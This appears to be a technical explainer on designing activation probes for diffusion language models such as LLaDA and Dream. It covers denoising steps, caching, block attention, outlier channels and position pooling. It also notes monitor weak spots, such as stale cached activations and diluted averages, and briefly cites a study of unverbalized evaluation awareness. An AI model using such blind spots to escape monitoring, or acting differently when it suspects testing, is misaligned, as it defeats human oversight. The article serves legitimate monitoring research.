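# Choosing the denoising step and sequence position for activation monitors in diffusion language models

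## How a diffusion language model writes and how a probe reads it

A diffusion language model generates text by starting from a row of blanks and filling them in over repeated passes. Most language models instead write from left to right, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and keep each token once they have produced it. Both kinds of model compute large vectors of numbers, called activations, for every position in the text. An activation monitor is a small classifier that uses these activations to estimate some property of the request or of the coming answer, such as whether the request is harmful or whether the answer will be correct.

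Such monitors take little extra compute, because the model has to compute the vectors anyway. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *D²-Monitor* that production systems such as Google's Gemini have begun to use them. Most experience with these monitors comes from left-to-right models, where an engineer picks a layer and a position to read. With a diffusion model, the engineer must also pick the pass, or denoising step. Picking a position is harder too, since many positions hold no word for most of the process.

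### Training on masked text

The masked kind of diffusion model learns from a fill-in-the-blanks exercise. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, describe the version behind LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that they trained from scratch. For each training text they draw a masking rate $m$ at random between 0 and 1. Each position then independently loses its word with probability $m$ and receives a mask symbol in its place. The model takes the damaged text and outputs, for every masked position at once, a probability for each word in the vocabulary. Training lowers the loss

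$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}} \log p(x_i \mid \text{damaged text})\right]$$

where $x_i$ is the word that originally stood at position $i$. (Nie and colleagues write $t$ for the masking rate; here $t$ always means the denoising step.)

Suppose three words of a six-word sentence are masked at $m = 0.5$, and the model gives the true words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms add up to 2.30, and dividing by $m$ gives a loss of 4.61. A lower masking rate hides each position less often, so dividing by $m$ gives each position the same average weight at every rate. Unmasked positions add nothing to the loss. Because $m$ covers the whole interval, a single network trains on both nearly intact text and fully masked sequences, and both occur during generation.

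To turn LLaDA into an assistant, Nie and colleagues then trained it on 4.5 million prompt-response pairs, masking only the response. They padded short responses with end-of-text symbols, which the model has to predict like any other word. LLaDA controls the length of its answers by predicting these symbols, so 128 response positions may hold a 20-word answer followed by 108 end-of-text symbols.

### Generation as a loop

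The user sets the response length and, in the basic scheme, the number of steps. Every response position starts masked. At each step, the model predicts a word for every masked position, and a reveal rule keeps some of those words and discards the rest. The partly filled text then becomes the input to the next step.

In this example, the prompt is "When does the library open?" and the model writes a six-word response in three steps, keeping the two most probable words at each step. The probabilities are invented, and a square stands for the mask symbol. The second column gives denoising progress $r$, the share of response positions already revealed when the step begins. *Subliminal Clocks* (Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) also uses this measure.

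| Step | $r$ | Text entering the pass | Best guesses at the masked positions | Words kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | □ □ □ □ □ □ | It 0.90, opens 0.85, at 0.70, ten 0.30, every 0.35, day 0.40 | It, opens |
| 1 | 0.33 | It opens □ □ □ □ | at 0.92, nine 0.45, on 0.50, weekdays 0.62 | at, weekdays |
| 2 | 0.67 | It opens at □ □ weekdays | nine 0.71, on 0.97 | nine, on |

At step 0, the model's best guess for the whole response was "It opens at ten every day". Three of those words did not appear in the final answer. In LLaDA's basic scheme, only the revealed words carry over from one step to the next, and the model recomputes everything else.

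In this example, the sampler fills every blank and then masks the least probable words again, a rule Nie and colleagues call low-confidence remasking. The rule that follows directly from the training scheme instead remasks words at random. When the masking rate falls from $m$ to $m'$, each newly predicted word is remasked with probability $m'/m$. For three equal steps, that probability is 2/3, then 1/2, then 0, so each pass reveals two words on average. Under both rules, a word that is not remasked in the pass that predicts it is never masked again.

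The choice of remasking rule can greatly affect accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Nie and colleagues ran the fine-tuned LLaDA with 512 response positions and 256 steps. It solved 72.0% of the problems with random remasking and 12.9% with low-confidence remasking. They attribute the low score to the padding, because the model trained on so many end-of-text symbols that it produces far too many of them under the low-confidence rule. They then divided the response into blocks of 32 positions and finished each block before starting the next, still using the low-confidence rule within each block. Accuracy rose to 73.8%. The base model, which had no such padding, did about equally well with and without blocks. In the library example, two blocks of three positions would have kept "weekdays" masked until "at" was in place.

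Newer models often drop the fixed number of tokens per pass. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses blocks of 32 tokens and reveals every token whose probability exceeds 0.95. If too few qualify, the sampler accepts a fixed number of the most probable ones. The number of passes therefore depends on how predictable the text is. The follow-up paper, *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026), reports that the larger LLaDA 2.0 model revealed 6.45 tokens per pass on a coding benchmark and 1.47 on a test of instruction following. At those rates, five passes reveal about 32 tokens of code but only 7 tokens on the instruction-following test. The step number alone is therefore a poor measure of how far along a response is, and comparing monitors across tasks also requires $r$ and the reveal rule.

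LLaDA 2.1 can also change words after revealing them. At each pass, the sampler may replace a revealed word if the model now gives a different word a probability above a second threshold. An optional setting extends this to finished blocks. With editing on, $r$ still measures how many positions hold a word, but some of those words may later change.

### The models, and which of them are current

Most of the probing evidence comes from LLaDA and Dream. Dream, described in *Dream 7B* (2025), was made by further training Qwen-2.5, a left-to-right model, to write by diffusion. Chiu and Liu (2026) probed both models in *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*. They report that LLaDA fills its response block by block, while Dream fills the positions where it is most confident, anywhere in the response. They also write that LLaDA was trained with block masking, but Nie and colleagues,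 who developed LLaDA, describe masking tokens independently throughout training and using blocks only at generation.

Both models have been followed by newer diffusion language models. LLaDA 2.0, from December 2025, comes in versions of 16 and 100 billion parameters, both converted from left-to-right models, and LLaDA 2.1 followed in February 2026. Ant Group, the Chinese technology company behind the series, released LLaDA 2.2 on 27 July 2026, according to Yicai's *蚂蚁正式发布LLaDA2.2* (2026). The new version adds Levenshtein editing, named after a measure of distance between texts that counts insertions, deletions and substitutions. If the model does insert and delete words, a word can change position between passes, so a monitor that reads position 40 on every pass might not be following the same word.

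Mercury 2 is a commercial diffusion model from the company Inception, and Liu and colleagues cite it for its speed of 1,009 tokens per second. Inception has since presented two successors, Mercury 2.5 in *Introducing Mercury 2.5* and the much larger Mercury 3 in *Diffusion at Scale* on 19 October 2026. Customers normally reach Mercury through an interface that returns only text, so outside researchers have no activations to study. Google also has a diffusion model, DiffusionGemma, which it built from the left-to-right Gemma 4. Comet, a machine-learning software vendor, describes DiffusionGemma as up to four times faster than Gemma 4 but somewhat lower in quality.

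### Counting the activations

We write $h(t, \ell, i)$ for the activation at denoising step $t$, layer $\ell$ and position $i$. In LLaDA, which has 32 layers, this is a vector of 4,096 numbers. Papers index steps and layers differently. Liu and colleagues number the steps backwards, so their step 1 is the final pass. Chiu and Liu count 33 layers in LLaDA and 29 in Dream, where Rulli and colleagues count 32 and 28. The extra layer is probably the word embeddings that feed the first layer.

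For a response of 128 positions written in 32 steps by a model with 32 layers, the count is

$$32 \text{ steps} \times 128 \text{ positions} \times 32 \text{ layers} = 131{,}072 \text{ vectors},$$

or some 537 million individual numbers at LLaDA's width, which is too much to keep for every request. A left-to-right model of the same shape produces $128 \times 32 = 4{,}096$ vectors. It computes each position once and reuses the result, because words that come later cannot affect a position before them. The prompt widens the gap further. LLaDA recomputes the prompt positions at every pass as well, so a prompt of 100 positions adds 102,400 vectors, against 3,200 in the left-to-right model.

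Block models such as LLaDA 2.0 fall in between. They compute each block using only that block and earlier ones, so the software can store the results for finished blocks. If the same 128 positions form four blocks of 32 with eight passes each, the count drops to $32 \times 32 \times 32 = 32{,}768$, not counting any extra pass needed to store a finished block. The first pass covers only the first block, so a monitor designed to read position 100 at step 0 would work on LLaDA but would have no activations to read in a block model.

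### Linear probes, margin and AUC

The standard tool for reading activations is the linear probe. It multiplies each component of the activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h, \qquad \text{margin} = w \cdot h - c.$$

A positive margin means the probe assigns the case to the class of interest, such as "harmful". The size of the margin shows how far the case lies from the decision threshold $c$. To get $w$ and $c$, an engineer collects activations from cases with known labels and fits the probe to them, usually in one of two ways.

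Logistic regression converts the margin to a probability, $1/(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, and searches for the weights that make the known labels most probable. A margin of 0 corresponds to 50% and a margin of 2 to 88%. The other method sets $w$ to the difference between the average activations of the two classes. It needs no search and is less likely to overfit when there are few examples, but it ignores how much each component varies within a class, which logistic regression can use. With 4,096 weights and a few hundred examples, logistic regression can usually separate the training cases perfectly even if the activations contain nothing relevant. Chiu and Liu had between 257 and 1,319 examples per task, and they compressed each vector to 64 components before fitting.

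A toy example with two-component activations illustrates the second method. Three harmful requests give $(4,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(2,3)$, with mean $(2,2)$. Three harmless ones give $(1,2)$, $(0,-1)$ and $(2,-1)$, with mean $(1,0)$. The difference of means is $w = (1,2)$, so each request's score is its first component plus twice its second. The harmful requests score 4, 6 and 8, and the harmless ones score 5, −2 and 0. The threshold is 3.5, halfway between the two classes' mean scores. The harmful requests have margins of 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5, so the probe catches all three. It also raises one false alarm, on the harmless request that scores 5, which has a margin of 1.5.

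A threshold of 5.5 would remove the false alarm but miss a harmful request. AUC, the most common summary of a probe's quality, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. The example has nine such pairs, and the positive case scores higher in all but one (a positive at 4 and a negative at 5), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC is convenient for comparing probes at different steps because it depends only on how each probe ranks the cases, even if their margins are on different scales. A monitor in use still needs a threshold, which AUC does not supply.

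### Why the usual positions do not carry over

Engineers who monitor left-to-right models often read the activations at the last position of the prompt. Each position in such a model draws only on itself and the positions before it, so no earlier position can reflect the whole prompt. The model also predicts the first word of its answer from this last position. The position usually holds the same template symbol in every conversation, which removes one source of irrelevant variation, and a monitor can read it before the model writes any of the answer. Chiu and Liu read this position in their left-to-right comparison model, Qwen-2.5-7B.

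The other common practice is to average the activations over the generated words. A false statement or an insult can appear anywhere in an answer, and averaging avoids the need to guess where. It also smooths out variation specific to individual words. But if only one word in a hundred carries the signal, averaging reduces it to about a hundredth of its strength.

In LLaDA, the last prompt position loses most of its advantages. Any position can use information from any other, so the complete request is equally available elsewhere, and the model predicts each response word at that word's own position. A 32-step run also produces 32 versions of the vector, all but the first computed with part of the answer already filled in.

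Averaging over generated words is impossible at step 0 because there are none. In the library example, the average would cover "It" and "opens" at step 1, then add "at" and "weekdays" at step 2. A change in the average between those steps could come from changes in the activations or simply from the added words. Averaging over all 128 response positions keeps the set of positions fixed, but with a 20-word answer, most of them hold masks early in the run and end-of-text symbols at the end.

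## What activations at prompt, masked and revealed positions depend on

LLaDA and Dream are transformers, so information moves between positions only through attention. At each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value from each position's activation. It compares a position's query with the keys of other positions, converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weighted average of the values to update that position's activation. Both models use bidirectional attention, in which every position can draw on every other.

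Only the revealed words carry over between steps, so in standard sampling, as *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes it, the current text determines every activation. If $x_t$ is the partly filled response entering step $t$, then

$$h(t,\ell,i) = F_{\ell,i}(\text{prompt}, x_t),$$

where the function $F_{\ell,i}$ depends only on the model's weights. LLaDA does not receive the step number as an input. It produces the same activations for the same partial text, whether the sampler needed five passes or ten to get there.

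### Later in the sentence and later in the process

A left-to-right model writes words in the order they appear in the sentence, but a diffusion model can write them in a different order. In the library example, the text entering step 1 is "It opens □ □ □ □" and the text entering step 2 is "It opens at □ □ weekdays". The table shows what the fourth position, which will end up holding "nine", can draw on at each of these steps, using the example's invented probabilities.

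| Position | Final word | Available to position 4 at step 1 | Available to position 4 at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | It, opens | the words | the words |
| 3 | at | a forming prediction (0.92) | the word |
| 5 | on | a forming prediction (0.50) | a forming prediction (0.97) |
| 6 | weekdays | a forming prediction (0.62) | the word |

At step 1, position 6 holds a mask. In the first layer, position 4 can receive only the information that there is a mask two places to the right. Over the following layers, position 6 receives information from the question and from "It opens", and the model's prediction there begins to shift towards "weekdays". The activations at position 4 can depend on that partial prediction in the deeper layers. At step 2, "weekdays" is part of the input, so the activations at position 4 can depend on the word itself from the first layer on.

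"Weekdays" comes after "nine" in the sentence but is generated first, so the model can use it when it predicts "nine". The word "on" also comes after "nine", but the sampler picks both words in the same pass. Neither choice can depend on the other, though each can depend on the prediction still forming at the other position.

An early activation read by a monitor may contain a good prediction of a word that the sampler has yet to choose, but it cannot contain the outcome of that choice. If the sampler always takes the most probable word and breaks no ties at random, the prompt determines the whole response, so a perfect predictor at step 0 is possible in principle. If the sampler draws words at random, some of the response depends on draws that have not happened yet.

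### How much masked positions tell each other

He, Welleck and Fried (2026), in *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, measured how much the model gains from forming predictions. They trained small diffusion models on logic puzzles. Some models had full attention, while in others a masked position could attend only to itself and to revealed positions. This restriction lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 68.1% on Sudoku and from 96.9% to 71.5% on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to match people with attributes.

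These models were trained separately, so some of the gap could come from training. He and colleagues also took a single trained language model and varied how many other masked positions it could use when filling a blank. More masked positions lowered the perplexity of its text from about 48 to 40. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and lower is better. In a related experiment with left-to-right generation, extra masked positions helped if the model had been trained to predict the words at those positions, and hurt if it had been trained only to predict the next word. The gain seems to come from forming predictions at the masked positions, not merely from the extra computation.

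LLaDA may rely on this exchange less than the puzzle models do. *d²Cache* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) traced attention through all of LLaDA's layers on a GSM8K problem, about halfway through a 256-step run. Masked positions received far less attention than prompt and revealed positions. This suggests that most of the content of a LLaDA activation comes from the prompt and the revealed words, but it is a single example, and attention weights alone do not show how much a position contributes to the result.

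### Prompt activations change as the answer fills in

*Esoteric Language Models* (2025) points out that with bidirectional attention, the keys and values at any position depend on the entire input, including masked positions. Activations at prompt positions can therefore come to carry information about the answer, even though the prompt stays the same. In the library example, the activations at "open" in the question can depend on six masks at step 0 and on "weekdays" at step 2.

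If a probe on prompt positions detects harmful requests better at step 20 than at step 0, the model may have processed the request further, or the prompt activations may have picked up harmful words from the answer. Either is useful for blocking a bad response, but only the first supports a claim that the model recognised the request as harmful. Even at step 0, the prompt activations depend on more than the prompt, because the number of masks in the input depends on the response length the user has set. A probe fitted with 128 response positions might need recalibrating for 512.

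Research on speeding up these models suggests how much prompt activations change. *dLLM-Cache* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared each position's keys, values and layer outputs between neighbouring steps and found that they stayed very similar throughout the prompt. *dKV-Cache* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that prompt positions attend mainly to each other. When the prompt's activations were computed once and never refreshed, Dream's accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 76.9% to 75.7%.

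So the model can work without most of the updates to the prompt, but neither group trained a probe to test whether a probe could use them. Small changes between neighbouring steps can add up. A cosine similarity of 0.999 corresponds to an angle of 2.6 degrees, so over the 31 transitions of a 32-step run the vector could turn by up to 79 degrees if every change went the same way. A probe also measures only one direction of the activation, so it can detect a change that barely affects the overall similarity.

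### What caching changes

Recomputing every position at every step is slow, so faster software stores keys and values and reuses them. This is exact in a left-to-right model, but *Attention Is All You Need for KV Cache in Diffusion LLMs* (2025) explains that in a diffusion model the stored keys and values become outdated as the text fills in. Every caching scheme for LLaDA or Dream is therefore an approximation, and the schemes differ in which positions they refresh and when.

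dLLM-Cache refreshes the prompt's cached activations at long intervals, for example every 100 steps. It refreshes the whole response more often, for example every 10 steps, and in between it fully recomputes only the quarter of response positions whose value vectors have changed most. With these settings, a 32-step run processes the prompt only once, at step 0. A monitor reading the prompt at step 20 will get either no activations or a copy from step 0. That copy contains no information about the words revealed since, and averaging it over the 32 steps adds no information.

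A partial refresh also leaves the response positions with activations from different steps. With 128 response positions, it recomputes 32 and leaves 96 with results from earlier steps. A monitor may label all 128 vectors "step 20" even though most were computed earlier.

Other caching schemes follow the blocks in which the sampler fills the response. Fast-dLLM, as Jiang and colleagues describe it, caches everything outside the current block. *dInfer* (2025) recomputes the current block and its immediate neighbours at each step, then refreshes the entire cache when the block is finished. After each refresh, prompt activations can depend on the newly finished block.

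A probe trained on activations from a model run without caching may lose accuracy when caching is on, even though the model produces almost the same text either way. Collecting the training activations with the caching settings used in deployment is safer.

### What block attention changes

The term "block" has two different meanings. The original LLaDA can fill its response block by block, but every position still attends to the whole sequence. While the sampler fills the first block, the masks of the later blocks are already in the input, and a monitor can read their activations. Once the second block contains words, activations in the prompt and the first block can depend on them.

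In LLaDA 2.0, positions cannot attend past the end of their own block. Suppose the library response consists of two blocks of three words, "It opens at" and "nine on weekdays". The activations at "nine" can depend on "weekdays" once the sampler has revealed it, but those at "opens" never can, because "opens" is in an earlier block. The prompt comes before both blocks, so its activations cannot depend on the response. The only exception would be a block that contains the end of the prompt and the start of the response, where activations at the prompt positions could depend on the response words in that block.

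| Setup | A prompt activation late in the run depends on | An activation in a finished early block depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention, no cache | the prompt and the current response | the prompt and the current response |
| dLLM-Cache, 32 steps | the prompt and the masks at step 0 | the prompt and the response at that position's last refresh |
| dInfer | the prompt and the response when the last block was finished | the same, or a more recent response if the position is next to the current block |
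| Block attention | the prompt | the prompt, earlier blocks and its own block |

Block attention makes prompt probes easier to interpret, because whatever they detect must come from the prompt. However, the prompt activations cannot improve as the model generates the answer. A monitor has to read activations at the response positions to use information from the answer.

### What masked and revealed positions hold

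Every masked position receives the same mask symbol as input, and LLaDA adds position information only inside attention. Before the first layer, all masked positions therefore hold the same vector, whatever the request, and a probe reading one at that point can do no better than chance. Attention in the later layers supplies all the useful information, namely where the position is, what surrounds it, and a developing prediction of its word. Rulli and colleagues also found a signal of denoising progress at every position.

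In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) tracked the forming prediction with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an activation from any layer, as though it were the last layer, and records the highest-scoring word. They checked how often this word matched the one in the finished text. In MDLM, a small diffusion model with 124 million parameters, the match at masked positions in the last layer rose from 3.6% at step 0 to 53.1% at the final step. The remaining mismatch probably arises because the sampler draws words at random instead of always taking the top one. At revealed positions, the match exceeded 80% by the middle layers, as expected, because the word is in the input.

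In the larger models, the predicted word appears more abruptly. Zhou and colleagues could read it from about layer 26 of 32 in LLaDA and layer 22 of 28 in Dream. The logit lens detects only predictions in the format of the model's output, so earlier layers may hold the same information in another form. A probe might be able to detect broader properties, such as the topic or tone of the coming answer, well before the exact word.

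Because Dream started as a left-to-right model, its output at each position predicts the word at the next position. Ma and colleagues had to allow for this shift in their cache. In the library example, Dream would predict "nine" from position 3. At step 2 that position already holds "at", so a revealed position carries the prediction forming for the blank after it. Similarly, the last prompt position predicts the first word of the response.

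Training puts no loss on revealed positions, where the word is already known, so it doesn't directly teach the model to predict anything there. Their activations are useful mainly as context for the remaining blanks. Zhou and colleagues found that Dream's match at revealed positions peaked at 97.6% halfway through a 64-step run and dropped to 66.4% at the last step. They attribute the drop to nearly complete texts being unfamiliar to the model. The missing loss may also contribute, since nothing in training ties the output at a revealed position to the visible word.

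When a pass selects a word, its input still has a mask at that position. In the library example, the sampler selects "weekdays" at step 1, and the first activation with "weekdays" as input comes at step 2. The sampler selects "nine" and "on" at step 2, the final step, so no activation has those two words as input. When a model writes 128 words in 32 equal steps, the same is true of the four words selected at the last step. For a monitor to read every word of the answer in its revealed state, the model must run one more pass over the finished text.

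Ma and colleagues found that LLaDA's keys and values change most when a position goes from masked to revealed. When they stored a position's keys and values in the pass that selected its word, and reused them for most of the text, accuracy fell to nearly zero. Storing them one step later fixed the problem. Jiang and colleagues tracked one position through a 256-step run. Its keys changed slowly until step 64, then quickly until the sampler revealed the word at step 98, and hardly at all after that. The fast phase probably reflects words appearing nearby, since 90% of LLaDA's newly revealed words were within ten positions of the word revealed just before.

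### DLM-Scope and the case for separate probes

If activations at masked and revealed positions encode different information, a classifier trained on one kind of position may work poorly on the other. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Dream and LLaDA, keeping masked and revealed positions separate. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large learned collection. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as mentions of audio equipment.

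Wang and colleagues masked ordinary text at random rates and ran the model once on each resulting passage. They trained one type of autoencoder only on activations at masked positions and the other only on activations at unmasked positions. Each autoencoder had about 16,000 features. They trained at six layers of each model, with six settings for how many features could be active at once, for a total of 36 autoencoders per model. Each model's training run used 150 million tokens.

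Masked and unmasked positions both yielded features that changed the model's output when Wang and colleagues added them to its activations during generation. They scored each intervention by how far it moved the text towards the intended concept, adjusted for fluency. In Dream, features from masked positions scored higher at layer 23 (0.24 against 0.16), and those from unmasked positions scored higher at layer 27 (0.38 against 0.29). So masked positions hold meaningful content, and neither kind of position is better at every depth. The scores do not measure how many features the two kinds of position share, which would more directly test whether one probe can serve both.

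Zhou and colleagues instead trained each autoencoder on a mixture of masking rates. They report that feature strength varied by less than 15% between masking rates. This is some evidence that a single classifier can work across steps, but weaker evidence that it can work across positions, because the comparison was between masking rates and not between masked and revealed positions. An easy way to test this for a given monitor is to fit one probe on all positions, then compute its AUC separately for masked and revealed ones.

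Wang and colleagues also tracked their features while Dream solved 800 GSM8K problems, revealing one word per step for 128 steps. At each position, they measured the overlap between the most active features at consecutive steps by dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in either. When the sampler revealed the most confident predictions first, features at masked positions changed a lot early on and then settled. In the deep layers, features at revealed positions kept changing even though the words were fixed.

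This can be consistent with the stable keys that the caching papers found after a word is revealed, because those papers measured distances between keys and values in LLaDA, and a small movement of the whole vector can change which features rank highest. For a probe on deep layers, the safest assumption is that the activation of a revealed word still depends on the step. The features changed less with a random reveal order, but Dream then solved only 8% of the problems, compared with 56% and 59% for the two confidence-based orders, so that run is weak evidence about normal use.

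### LLaDA's outlier channel

Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, found that one component of LLaDA's activations, number 3848 of 4,096, is up to five times as large as the next largest. It stays this large at every position in the text through roughly the first half of the layers, and masking part of the text made almost no difference. Removing the component reduced LLaDA's accuracy on a small set of GSM8K problems from 83% to 0%, and the model answered one question by repeating the word "buy". Removing the largest component of Llama-3.1-8B, a left-to-right model of nearly the same design, reduced accuracy by 4 percentage points.

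A channel like this can spoil a probe that does not rescale its inputs. Take a probe with two channels. Channel $a$ carries the signal, with an average of 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Channel $b$ is the outlier, with an average of 100, a standard deviation of 5 and no relation to harm. An engineer fits the probe by the difference of means, using 50 requests of each class. The weight on $a$ comes out near 1. The weight on $b$ should be 0, but with so few examples the difference between the two sample means has a standard error of

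$$5 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{50} + \frac{1}{50}} = 1,$$

so a weight of 1 or −1 on $b$ is an ordinary result. With a weight of 1 on each channel, the average scores of the two classes on new requests are still only 1 apart, while the standard deviation of the score has grown from 1 to $\sqrt{1^2 + 5^2} \approx 5.1$. If both channels vary independently and follow normal distributions, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{gap between class means}}{\sqrt{2} \times \text{standard deviation}}\right),$$

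where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Channel $a$ alone gives an AUC of 0.76. Adding the outlier reduces it to 0.56, barely better than guessing.

The remedy is to standardise each channel by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, both taken from the training data. The same chance difference in $b$ then produces a weight of only 0.2, and the AUC returns to about 0.76. Scaling every activation to the same total length is not a substitute, because the outlier makes up much of that length and the other channels shrink whenever it grows.

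The size of the problem in LLaDA depends on how much the channel varies between requests. Conzelmann and colleagues compare the channel to a constant bias, and an exactly constant channel would get a weight of zero and do no harm. But even a small drift between steps can make a threshold wrong. If the average of $b$ rises from 100 to 102 between two steps, a weight of 1 raises every score by 2, twice the gap between the classes. The AUC at the later step would stay the same, but a threshold set at the earlier step would flag far too many requests.

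The channel can also make cosine similarity between whole activations misleading. Conzelmann and colleagues found that LLaDA's early layers look almost identical by this measure, but considerably less similar without the channel. For the same reason, LLaDA's activations could look more stable between denoising steps than they are.

Dream's activations closely resemble those of Qwen-2.5, the model it was built from, and do not share LLaDA's pattern. *Quantization Meets dLLMs* (2025) reports that Dream still has outliers, and describes some outliers in diffusion models as very large values at just a few tokens. Standardising the channels is therefore sensible for Dream as well, though a few extreme positions can still dominate an average over the text.

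## Choosing and pooling sequence positions

With a 100-position prompt and a 128-position response, LLaDA computes 228 activations per layer at every denoising step. A monitor has to turn them into one score, either by reading a single position or by pooling several. In the table, $z_i = w \cdot h(t,\ell,i)$ is a linear probe's score at position $i$, and $M_t$ and $V_t$ are the average activations of the masked and revealed response positions at step $t$.

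| Rule | Score | Can detect | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template position | $z_{i^*}$ | properties of the whole request | details that attention does not carry to that position |
| Mean over prompt or response | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i$ | signals spread over many positions | signals at a few positions |
| Separate means | $w_M \cdot M_t + w_V \cdot V_t$ | signals that differ between masked and revealed positions | signals at a few positions |
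| Region means | $\sum_g w_g \cdot (\text{mean of region } g)$ | signals that stay in one part of the text | signals that move between regions |
| Maximum | $\max_i z_i$ | a strong signal at one position | weak signals at many positions |
| Learned attention | $\sum_i \alpha_i\,(v \cdot h_i)$ | signals at positions the probe can recognise | signals at positions with low weight |

For a linear probe, scoring the average activation gives the same result as averaging the scores, so the software needs to keep only one vector per step. To use the maximum score instead, it has to score every position before discarding the activations.

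### Fixed template positions

A chat model wraps every request in the same template. *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the templates for LLaDA and Dream. LLaDA's template has a few markers before the request, which open the text and the user's turn, and a few after it, which close that turn and open the assistant's. Dream's template also begins with a short system message. However long the request is, an engineer can find the early markers by counting from the start of the text and the late ones by counting back from the end of the prompt.

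In a left-to-right model, template tokens before the request carry no information about it. In masked diffusion models, however, *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin et al., 2025) found refusal-related information at template tokens both before and after the request. Block attention would limit this. In LLaDA 2.0, a template token in the first block cannot use information from any part of the request that falls in a later block.

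In other language models, a single position can work for some predictions but not all. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used the last prompt position to predict whether a model's first attempt at each of 444 programming tasks would pass its tests. Prompt length alone predicted this better than chance, so the paper also tested what remained of each activation component after fitting it to prompt length. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compared positions for predicting a behaviour linked to a model's awareness of being tested. The best position was the header that opens the assistant's turn, with a median AUC of 0.66 over four benchmarks, compared with 0.61 for the same probe at the start of the model's reasoning. On two of the benchmarks, the result at the header did not differ significantly from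 chance.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that using only the last position gave consistently poor results. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, then tested six pooling rules on six datasets unlike the training data. The mean and two kinds of weighted average did best. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes often depend on words throughout the conversation. A single position works only if the activations there already contain the relevant information.

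### How averaging dilutes a signal

Suppose a behaviour raises the probe score by 1 at 4 of 128 response positions. Every score also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, which stands for everything that affects the score but is unrelated to the behaviour. Averaging all 128 positions reduces the shift to $4/128 = 0.031$ and the noise to $1/\sqrt{128} = 0.088$. The signal-to-noise ratio, the shift divided by the standard deviation of the noise, is therefore about 0.35. In general, if a behaviour shifts $k$ of $n$ positions by $\delta$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$,

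$$\text{SNR} = \frac{k\,\delta}{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma}.$$

Reading one affected position gives a ratio of 1, and averaging only the four affected positions gives 2. The table gives the AUC for these ratios and also covers the case where the noise has a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of positions.

| Positions averaged | SNR, independent noise | AUC, independent noise | SNR, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
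| All 128 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A region of 32 that contains all four | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| One affected position | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| The four affected positions | 2.00 | 0.92 | 1.75 |

Correlation matters because averaging cannot remove noise that the positions share. With a correlation of $\rho$ between every pair, the variance of the mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr),$$

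which approaches $\rho\sigma^2$ as $n$ grows, instead of zero. With $\rho = 0.1$, averaging all 128 positions reduces the noise only to 0.33, while the shift is still 0.031. Some correlation is likely in LLaDA, since every position draws on the same prompt and an unusual topic can move all the scores together.

A probe can also subtract shared noise if it receives the mean of the four affected positions and the mean of the other 124 as separate inputs, because it can give the second a negative weight. In the correlated case, the difference between the two means has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 2.1, compared with 1.75 for the four positions alone.

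Some properties belong to individual positions, and averaging over positions removes them. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) gives an example from long addition. A digit is ready to be worked out once the carry into its column is known. If the column to its right adds 5 and 4, the carry depends on columns further right, unless the answer digit below the 5 and 4 is already visible. The experiment fitted a linear score to the final activations to rank ready masked positions above the others. The benefit of filling in the highest-ranked position first varied by model. Averaging these scores over the answer would not show which digit to fill in next.

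### Regions and padding

Padding often dilutes the signal in LLaDA. For example, if a 20-word answer has 108 end-of-text symbols and a behaviour raises the score by 1 at every word, the signal-to-noise ratio is 4.5 over the 20 words but 1.8 over all 128 positions, assuming independent noise.

At step 0, no position holds an end-of-text symbol, but the model's predictions already indicate where the padding will be. *Survival-Guided Length Control for Efficient Diffusion Language Models* (2026) estimated answer length from the end-of-text probabilities on the first pass of LLaDA's base model. Recomputing the estimate at step 10 changed it by an average of 4 to 9 tokens, depending on the task. A monitor could therefore average activations only over the positions within the estimated length, plus a margin of perhaps ten to avoid cutting off the end of a short answer.

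Predictions also become less specific further into the response. *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs* (2025) ran a masked diffusion model once on each of 100 prompts, with 128 masks after each prompt. The model made sharper predictions related to the content at early positions, and mostly predicted common words, punctuation and end-of-text symbols at distant ones. At step 0, the first 32 response positions may therefore contain more useful information than the last 32.

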